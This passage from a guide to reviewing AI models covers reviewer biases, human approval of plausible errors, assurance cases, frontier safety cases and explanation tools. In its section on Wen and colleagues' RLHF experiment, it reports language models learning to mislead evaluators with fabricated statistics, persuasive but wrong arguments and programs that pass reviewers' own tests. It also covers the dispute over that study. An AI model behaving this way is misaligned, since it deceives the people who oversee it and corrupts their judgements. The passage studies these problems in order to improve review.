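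The study had three evaluators, so its findings are case notes rather than measurements. The chatbots' answers also differed in many ways besides length, so the study can't show that length caused the good scores. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, but this is hard to establish because the questions and scoring forms also changed between rounds.

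Their findings on citations seem to conflict with the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, in which people relied less on wrong answers that cited sources. The difference probably depends on whether people open the sources. Following a citation makes an error easier to find, but an answer looks more credible to a reviewer who only counts its citations.

Comments in program code can also act as a surface cue. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions, with or without AI-written explanatory comments, and measured how similar the programmers' submitted solutions were to the AI's. The comments affected how much of the code people adopted, whatever their expertise, even though comments don't change how a program runs. Adopting the code is not in itself an error, and comments may help people understand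 good code, but it would be unwise to assume that experienced programmers ignore them.

Reviewers' written reasons are the best place to look for this bias. Comments such as "thorough", "well explained" and "several sources given" describe the presentation, while "the second source gives 12%, and so does the answer" records a check against a source.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive errors

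Developers often train language models on human approval, so the models may learn to exploit these biases. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of plausible errors, the training may reward plausibility instead of correctness.

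In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared people's judgements of the same models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two small models that are now old, Llama 2 7B for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for writing programs.

For question answering, the researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

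Evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. They sampled 250 questions for each task and tried two reward models for question answering. One was trained on people's judgements of answers in this task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available, to imitate how the students checked programs.

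| Setting | Change in approval | Misses before training | Misses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models had become hardly any more accurate. The miss rates (which the paper calls false positive rates) include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the questions does not explain the rise. Evaluators approved more of the trained models' wrong outputs than they would have by tossing a coin, which would have approved about half.

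Laziness doesn't explain the higher error rate either. The question-answering evaluators used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible people didn't cause the overall increase.

The model's errors were less obvious after training. Before training, an argument might begin by defending answer A and end by defending B. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics.

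In programming, the students' testing habits helped errors pass. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. This resembles Wason's students proposing 8, 10, 12, though the time limit may also have contributed. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests a student wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied even more on testing. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%, yet only the trained model's program passed every test the students wrote.

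The question-answering passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 English words), which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. Evaluators with three minutes had to search the passage selectively and rely on the model's argument. A reviewer with a whole afternoon might miss far fewer errors, but one with a long queue of outputs might be about as rushed as these evaluators.

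### The dispute over the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the experiment. They had planned to build on the work but found serious problems in the code that trained the models.

The code cut each story so short that an estimated 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. This estimate came from asking another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the full and shortened stories. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story, so it could not tell whether the argument matched the text. Under these conditions the language model could still learn to sound convincing, even though it could seldom learn to answer correctly.

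The original paper's first author told the critics that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them, and that the paper does not mention the restriction.

They then repeated the training in one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the full stories to both Llama and the reward model, and had Llama reason before it answered. Llama's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed close to 50% while the reward went up.

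In another run, the critics kept the newer model and their other changes but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not return. This run does not support the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. The change of model or the reasoning step must also have made a difference, and the critics did not test the two separately.

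The critics did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. In the programming setting, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged the dense style that confused the students.

The findings about human judgement therefore still hold. Even before the disputed training, evaluators who had the passage in front of them approved over 40% of the wrong answers, and students who could run the programs approved about 30% of the wrong ones. People also missed more errors in the trained models' outputs, whatever caused those models to write that way. It is unclear whether ordinary RLHF, with a properly informed reward model, would cause such a rise. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but they think the experiment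 greatly exaggerates the effect.

It is risky to treat a rise in human approval as a rise in accuracy, because in this experiment approval rose while accuracy barely did. But reviewers should not assume that every model trained on approval has become more deceptive.

### Labels that name the author

Reviewers often know who or what produced an item, and this can change how closely they check it. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), Nahar, Tripto and colleagues showed 505 online participants in the United States the same comments on news articles under different labels. The label attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and one group saw no label. Each participant rated 32 comments for logical accuracy from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional.

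| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments received similar ratings under every label, with an average of 3.84. Participants who believed a human had written the comments rated fallacies only about half a point below sound arguments, while participants who saw no label rated them about 1.4 points below. The human label seems to have made people less critical. Participants who saw the AI label gave ratings close to those of participants who saw no label.

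People in the two groups with mainly human labels spent about three minutes less on the task, yet they were just as confident as those who saw the AI labels. So confidence is a poor guide to how carefully a reviewer has looked. The labels could not have helped anyone, because humans with AI assistance had written all the comments.

These ratings came from members of the public, who did not have to approve anything. Results from experiments on program code are less consistent. Singh and colleagues found no supported effect of an AI label. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller experiments that did find one. In Huang and colleagues' study, 37 students accepted code changes slightly less often when the changes were labelled as machine-written. In Tang and colleagues' study, 28 students did some kinds of checking more thoroughly, and performed better,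 when they knew that a language model had written the code.

A code author's rank may bias reviewers more than disclosed AI use does. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained planted errors. The researchers randomly varied whether the author was presented as a junior or a principal engineer and whether AI use was disclosed. Of the two, only seniority biased the reviews.

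Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving it. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would withhold approval from AI-written code, compared with 19.4% for human-written code. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-generated changes without further explanation, even when the changes had passed automated checks. Their code review experience made no detectable difference.

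Both surveys asked the same people about human and AI authors, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* always asked about human authors first and treats the measured gap as an upper limit. More importantly, the surveys measured what people say they do, while the experiment by Singh and colleagues measured decisions and found no supported difference. A review leader shouldn't accept "we are always careful with AI output" as evidence of care.

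If the record includes each item's author, the leader can compare how long reviewers spent on different authors' items and how many questions they asked. A senior colleague's work may deserve quicker approval if it is usually better, so the comparison is most useful for items of similar difficulty and risk.

### Priming by earlier comments

Reviewers often see comments that a colleague has already written. These comments can prime them to think of some kinds of error more than others. A reviewer who reads "check the rounding here" will probably look for rounding errors elsewhere but may be less alert to a missing security check.

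The evidence for the harmful half of this effect is mixed. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli had 85 developers review code with planted errors, sometimes with an existing comment that pointed to one of them. If the comment concerned a type of error that reviewers do not normally consider, participants were more likely to find another error of that type. The researchers found no sign that the comment made participants miss other types.

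A complete review may narrow a reviewer's attention more than a single comment does. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs either from scratch or starting from an automatically generated review. Those who started from the generated review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They reported more minor problems than those who worked from scratch, but not a larger number of serious ones.

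The two results are compatible because a single comment leaves the reviewer most of the code to explore, while a full list of problems can make the search look finished. The review leader can check for this by comparing where each reviewer's comments fall. If the second reviewer commented only on passages the first had already marked, perhaps only the first searched the code, even though both signed the review.

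## Organising the review

The person running the review can limit the effect of these biases by deciding in advance who reviews, what they see first, how long they have and what happens when they disagree. Some of these decisions are supported by experiments, and others only by standards and professional opinion.

### Who reviews, and how independent they are

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Technically independent reviewers did not build the system. Managerially independent reviewers choose what to examine and report to someone outside the development team. Financially independent reviewers have a budget that the developers cannot cut. A reviewer can have one kind and lack another. For example, a colleague from another team may never have worked on the model but still report to the manager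 who promised the release date.

An independent reviewer has one less motive to approve a model, but can still lack the knowledge needed to find its errors. The second reviewer in the hospital-tag case had no stake in the result and still missed the shortcut.

US bank regulators ask for "effective challenge" of models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the people who provide it as experts with the skill to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. It also ties the quality of a validation to the rigour of the work rather than to reporting lines, so having a separate validation department is little evidence that models are validated well.

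This text dates from April 2026. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), withdraws the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, so any bank procedure that cites SR 11-7 is out of date. The new guidance is not enforceable, and regulators expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models, except generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision). A bank can apply it directly to a classifier that scores loan applications, but has to work out its own controls for a chatbot.

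A field experiment on pollution audits gives some idea of how much financial independence improves reviews. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer factories.

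The experiment changed the payment, the assignment and the checking together, so it can't show which of them mattered most. A company that picks and pays the evaluator of its own model is in much the same position as those factories. The comparison is limited, though, because an evaluator may miss an error in a learned model out of ignorance, which a central fund would not fix.

Outside reviewers need time to learn the system and someone who can answer their questions. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents would pause the review of an AI-authored change because nobody clearly owned it, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored change. One workable arrangement is to name a developer who must answer questions but has no say in the verdict, though only professional judgement supports this.

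Reviewers should also be independent of each other. Two outsiders who read the same briefing and talk before writing anything down may well miss the same errors, in which case the second reviewer adds less to the estimate of remaining errors. Having them write separate notes before they talk takes almost no extra effort.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who records her own answer before seeing the model's can compare the two. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 participants. Some saw an AI system's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these three designs than when they saw everything straight away.

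People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. The designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. The main comparison combined the three designs, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from answering first.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, varying only whether they saw its findings at the start or after recording a provisional answer. Radiologists who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. So reviewers who answer first can be expected to miss fewer of a model's errors but raise more false alarms. This is usually a good trade before release, when a false alarm leads to a second look and a missed error may reach patients.

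Answering first did not lengthen the task. But when these radiologists disagreed with the tool, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. A review leader who adopts this order should therefore send every disagreement to a second person instead of leaving the choice to the reviewer.

When writing a complete answer first is impractical, as with a 500-line program, the reviewer can still write down what a correct program should return for several inputs, including awkward ones, before opening it. Some reviewers also rewrite part of the difficult logic themselves. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 20.5% of respondents reported doing this when checking AI-authored changes, compared with 11.1% for human-authored ones. For a release decision, the equivalent is to write down the required score for each subgroup before anyone sees the results. This is an extrapolation, because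 the experiments tested single answers and not release decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the output. It does not prescribe the order in which they should see information. A warning alone is unlikely to be enough, since the one on ChatGPT made little difference to medical students. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

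These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 concerns people who oversee a system in use. A validator's job is to check that these people can oversee it, which means watching typical users deal with wrong outputs.

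### Checklists or open search

Reviewers can search freely or work through a checklist. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), an online experiment with 150 participants, compared the two approaches for finding security flaws. Most participants had at least three years' experience as professional developers. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when the researchers had tailored it to the code and its flaws.

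In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had participants review code freely, with a checklist, or with a guided checklist that led them through the code step by step. The guided checklist worked better on a simple review and the ordinary checklist on a complex one, but neither was strongly related to performance overall. Most participants had little or no experience of reviewing code.

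Both experiments concerned program code. If the results carry over to learned models, telling reviewers to spend half an hour looking only for shortcuts may help more than giving them a form with forty boxes. A narrow instruction may also distract them from other errors, so they need an open search as well, which should come first, as in the one-page briefing.

A checklist is still useful as a record of what reviewers covered, provided that each entry requires them to report a result. Reviewers can tick off "Have you considered shortcuts?" without running a test, so a better entry is "Which images did you run with the corner covered, and how many answers changed?" This advice on wording is professional opinion.

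### Time per item

Reviewers find fewer errors when they hurry. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers had reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects they removed, even after the analysis accounted for differences in ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, developers found more than half of the defects in their code but still missed many. The researchers did not assign the speeds at random, and no comparable rate exists for material such as chest X-rays or chatbot answers.

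Before setting a deadline, a review leader can at least estimate how many errors a reviewer will catch and miss. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 200 long answers, of which 20 are wrong. At three minutes each, she can read them all. If she detects 35% of the errors, about the rate Wen and colleagues' evaluators achieved in three minutes with the trained model in one setting, she flags 7 wrong answers and approves 13. At fifteen minutes each, she reads only 40 answers, about 4 of them wrong. If the extra time raises her detection rate to 80%, an assumed figure, she flags about 3 wrong answers and approves about 1.

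The fast review finds more errors but also approves 13 wrong answers. The slow review leaves 160 answers visibly unchecked. If each approved answer goes straight to a customer, the slow review is safer, as long as the unchecked answers are withheld.

Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities from most to least time-consuming. For AI-authored changes, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 to 4.91, and understanding the author's intention from the description moved down from 2.98 to 4.01. These rankings are relative, so they don't show whether reviewers would spend more time in total.

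### How reviewers record disagreement

Oliveira and colleagues' three evaluators disagreed about the answer on a train journey. An average score would have hidden this disagreement, which was the most informative part of the result. One evaluator could have noticed an error, or the three could have understood "relevance" differently.

The record should keep each reviewer's first judgement, with the reason and the time, and list the outcome of any discussion separately. Reviewers who change their minds should write down why. A note such as "opened the second source and found the figure" gives a reason to trust the new verdict, whereas "agreed after discussion" may mean only that the reviewer deferred to a senior colleague.

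No experiment described here tests whether such records reduce misses. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) bases its case for them on a review of 46 papers and the team's own experience. It recommends keeping challenges, replies and rejected arguments, because a later reviewer can learn as much from a rejected objection as from an accepted one. It also recommends noting the remaining risk and what event should reopen the question. Writing all this down takes time, so it makes sense to reserve the full record for disagreements that could change the decision.

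### Who can block acceptance

A reviewer who finds a serious error needs the authority to stop the release, or the finding is only advice. This is why the Federal Reserve's definition of effective challenge includes standing. Under the same guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. A review leader can apply this rule to other kinds of model, since it covers what to do when the deadline arrives before the review is finished.

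The survey by Rahman and colleagues has the most detailed figures on what reviewers think they would do if part of a code change was probably not wrong but they could not verify it in time.

| What respondents would typically do | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for specific further evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
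| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |

The remaining 5% in each column answered that it varies. The respondents reported their own behaviour, and the researchers did not observe any reviews. Respondents could tick "block" without keeping a colleague waiting or missing a release date. The researchers recruited volunteers through public repositories and LinkedIn, so the respondents may care more about review than most developers do.

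Even if the 43.9% all did as they said, they would block only changes they doubted, and a plausible error often raises no doubt. When asked what usually convinces them that they have checked enough, 55.2% of respondents chose being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves for AI-authored changes, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones. Only 23.8% chose tests of the risky behaviour for AI-authored changes, compared with 41.0% for human-authored ones. This greater reliance on reasoning is reassuring only if reviewers think of the right cases, and the students in Wen and colleagues' pilot study tended to avoid the difficult ones.

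Before the review starts, the leader should write down who can block acceptance, on what grounds, and who can overrule them. Anyone who overrules a block should sign a statement describing the remaining doubt. Giving people the power to block leads to delays and wrongly rejected models, and more of both when the false alarm rate is higher. These recommendations also rest on professional opinion.

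### Reviewing an assurance case

Reviewers who decide on a whole system often work from an argument called an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties this argument to a given context, so a case that shows a pneumonia classifier is safe in a referral hospital does not cover its use in an outpatient clinic.

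A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any test to settle, so the people writing the assurance case break it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives the example of a claim that a test process is sound, which rests on three narrower claims: the method of judging test results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the testers used the software that will go into service.

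The reviewer should ask whether all three could be true and the main claim still false. This is possible if something else can spoil a test, so the case needs a further claim, with its own evidence, that nothing else can. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished argument to be deductive throughout, meaning that the narrower claims guarantee the broader one. While a case is incomplete, they suggest filling each gap with a placeholder claim that "something" is missing, which stays visibly unsupported until someone deals with it.

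A recorded reason for doubt is called a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true. An undercutting defeater applies, for example, if the developers checked their method of judging test results on the previous version of the system and some requirements have since changed. The method may still be sound, but the old check can't establish that for the changed requirements.

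This example shows why evidence that fits a claim may be worthless. Evidence has weight only if it would be less likely to appear were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim that expresses this:

weight = (P(e if c) − P(e if not c)) / (P(e if c) + P(e if not c))

Here P(e if c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e if not c) is its probability if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits both possibilities equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby think that asking the question and answering "low", "medium" or "high" brings most of the benefit, and they do not recommend putting numbers on most evidence.

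Reviewers can look for defeaters step by step, or they can build a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases about autonomous systems with learned components. They recommend countercases for finding sources of doubt, and they held two workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters in the templates. Lists of common defeaters can also help. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from published cases into seven categories. Its examples, from small drones, include a model trained without the wind patterns around tall buildings and a wind test that left out turbulence.

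### A worked example: pedestrians at night

Suppose a company wants to run self-driving cars in one city. It claims that at night the car's detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres on lit streets, and at least 99% on unlit streets. As evidence, it reports that the detector found 9,930 of the 10,000 pedestrians (99.3%) in a set of night-time test pictures.

The reviewers record three defeaters.

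| Defeater | Kind | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds fewer than 99% of pedestrians on unlit streets | Rebutting | Separate scores for lit and unlit streets, with enough pedestrians in each |
| The test pictures come from the same drives as the training pictures | Undercutting | A new test on streets and dates that are absent from the training data |
| The people who marked the pedestrians could not see everyone in the dark | Undercutting | Reference answers from a thermal camera, or a trial with people at known positions |

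The first defeater turns out to be right. Only 400 of the 10,000 pedestrians were on unlit streets, and the detector found 340 of them, or 85%. On lit streets it found 9,590 of 9,600, or 99.9%, which raised the overall rate. Further argument cannot justify the claim as it stands. The company can improve the detector and test it again, or restrict the claim to lit streets and add evidence that the car will not drive itself anywhere else.

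A new test needs enough pedestrians. If the detector finds all 299 pedestrians on unlit streets, the reviewers could reasonably accept the 99% detection rate, because a detector with a true rate below 99% would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. If it misses even one, they would need more pedestrians. The 299 must also be separate encounters, because ten frames of the same man crossing a road are close to one observation.

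To answer the second defeater, reviewers need a record of which drives supplied which pictures. Video frames taken a second apart are almost identical, so a detector trained on one could score well on the other by memorising the street. Reviewers can reject the defeater if the score stays high on new streets and dates. If the company has lost the records, the defeater remains unanswered, even though nobody has shown that the detector is bad.

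The third is the easiest to overlook, because the reference answers and the detector miss the same people. If neither the labellers nor the detector noticed someone in dark clothes, the test does not count that person as a miss. Suppose a good detector would have a 95% chance of a score this high, and a poor one would still have an 80% chance because the labels leave out the people it misses. The weight of the evidence is then (0.95 − 0.80) / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.09. If thermal cameras supply the reference answers and a poor detector's chance falls to 5%, the weight of the same score rises to 0.90. The probabilities are invented, but they show the reviewer why new labels might be worth more than another 10,000 pictures.

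A countercase would start from the claim that the detector misses more than one pedestrian in a hundred on unlit streets. Its author would look for support in test drivers' reports of late braking, in pictures where the detector was barely confident, and in the camera's limits in low light. The author might find the 85% this way even if nobody had thought of splitting the score.

Resolving the three defeaters would not complete the case, because the detector is only one part of the car. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes a small fragment of an argument about cyber misuse with seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer would have to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993 to the power of seven is about 0.95. This calculation assumes that the components are independent,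 and an argument that reaches the same claim by two separate routes could need less confidence in each. Even so, reviewers who are "pretty sure" about every step of a long case have little reason to be sure about the whole.

### Do the authors only argue for what they want?

People write safety cases to get systems accepted, so they may collect only the evidence that helps. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, made this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe. The fire that destroyed a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board, supports her objection. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod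 was safe anyway because it had flown for some thirty years.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern, since the people writing the case are trying to support the system. They regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that these are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They therefore want the writers to challenge their own case as they build it. At every step, the writers consider the opposite claim, ask whether the evidence could fit it too, and record the defeaters and the answers to them. The writers may treat a belief as justified only when they have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some residual doubts may stay, provided that someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

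Writing down defeaters works better against carelessness than against a strong wish to finish, because the people who want the system accepted also choose the defeaters and can fill a case with ones that are easy to answer. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws. These outsiders need access to the evidence and must come early enough to change the design, which takes up the developer's time and requires it to share some confidential information.

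Psychology offers some evidence that considering the opposite reduces bias. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with firm opinions mixed evidence about capital punishment. Asking them to consider whether they would have judged a study the same way had its results pointed in the other direction reduced their bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased. A reviewer can similarly ask, "Would I accept this test if it had gone against the model?" The students were judging a political question, so the size of the effect in an engineering review is unknown.

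There is less direct evidence on defeaters. Gohar and colleagues built their taxonomy from six safety arguments in ten papers and tried it on a drone case they were developing themselves. They demonstrated the later Defeater Cards on two case studies and left user studies to future work. Such work can show that people can write useful defeaters, but not that reviewers who write them find more faults than reviewers who spend the same time reading the case closely. To test that, researchers could plant known gaps in several assurance cases, randomly assign reviewers to the two methods, and compare detection rates and false alarms. Until someone runs this test on cases about learned models, a long list of answered defeaters is evidence of effort, and the reviewer still has to judge the answers.

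### Safety cases before training continues

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have begun to apply these ideas before a model is finished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In such a run, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The model may use tools during these attempts, so a failure can cause harm long before release.

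OpenAI wants the documentation to reach the standard of a safety case eventually. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that the cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Reviewers face a problem like the one with the outdated check on test results, because evidence from the first week of training may reveal little about the model in the sixth. Every such case therefore starts with an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that its evidence supports its conclusion. Any answer to that doubt would have to include new tests during the training run and a rule for stopping the run.

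OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and again before release to others. It also reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet its safety standards. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure that the September guidelines would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice.

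These are OpenAI's own statements about its reviews, and they only partly explain whether a review can block a training run. Its safety advisory group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. An outsider judging whether such a review was adequate would want to know when these bodies must be consulted and whether either can stop a run that the developers want to continue.

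## Using explanation tools without being misled

A test score does not show why a model gave its answers, so developers build explanation tools that show which inputs, concepts or training examples appear to drive an output. In experiments, these tools have sometimes helped people confirm a shortcut they already suspected, but have rarely helped them find an unsuspected one.

### What the tools compute

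Feature attribution scores each part of an input by its effect on the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map. The simplest version, the gradient, measures how much a slight change in each pixel's brightness would change the model's score for a class. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradients.

Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, usually black, and changes it gradually into the real one. It adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the blank. If the blank is black, a pixel that is black in the real image always scores zero, even if the model relies on it being black. Guided backpropagation traces the class score backwards through the network and discards negative signals at each step. LIME and SHAP, which also work on text and tables, fit a simple model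 to the original model's behaviour around a single input and take the scores from the simple model.

A heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model responds to there. If a patch over a lung is highlighted, the model could be responding to a shadow, the overall brightness or the edge of a chest drain.

Concept activation measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the reviewer has chosen, such as "hospital tag". The reviewer collects images with and without the tag, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups using the network's internal values at one layer. This gives a direction, v, that leads from "no tag" to "tag". The tool then calculates how much the class score would rise if the internal values moved slightly in that direction:

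sensitivity = (gradient of the class score) · v

The best-known version is called TCAV. It can test only the concepts on the reviewer's list.

Ranking of influential training examples starts from one prediction and looks for the training examples that affected it most. It estimates how much the model's error on a test input would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Retraining the model for each of several thousand examples would take too long, so influence functions approximate the answer:

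influence = −(gradient of the test error)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training example's error)

If a classifier relies on a printed code, the training examples ranked most influential for an image with the code should also have the code. The reviewer still has to notice that these images have the code in common, not the disease.

### Testing the tools on planted shortcuts

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested all three kinds of tool on models with planted shortcuts. Each model sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded knee X-rays for arthritis or identified ten breeds of dog. To plant a shortcut, the researchers added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a background blur) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, that class was children who had not reached puberty.

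A model may ignore a signal that someone adds to its training data, so the researchers measured each model's reliance on it:

spurious score = P(model predicts class j with the signal added, if it predicted another class without it)

Here j is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to the other four age groups. If adding the tag makes it assign 180 of them to the pre-puberty group, its score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a shortcut if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals. They called a model normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals, though such a model could still rely on some other shortcut.

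They then compared explanations using three measures and a variant of the third. For heat maps, each measure is the visual similarity of two maps, where 1 means identical. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The figures below are for SmoothGrad.

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag, hand X-rays | Tag, dogs | Blur, hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
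| Known shortcut | Shortcut model on an image with the signal; ideal map marking only the signal | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model and normal model on an image without the signal | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| False alarm | Shortcut model and normal model on an image with the signal | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| False alarm, variant | Normal model on an image with the signal; ideal map marking only the signal | 0.53 | 0.73 | Not given |

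A high value is good in the first row and bad in the others. The maps marked a visible tag fairly well but barely marked the blur, even on images that contained it.

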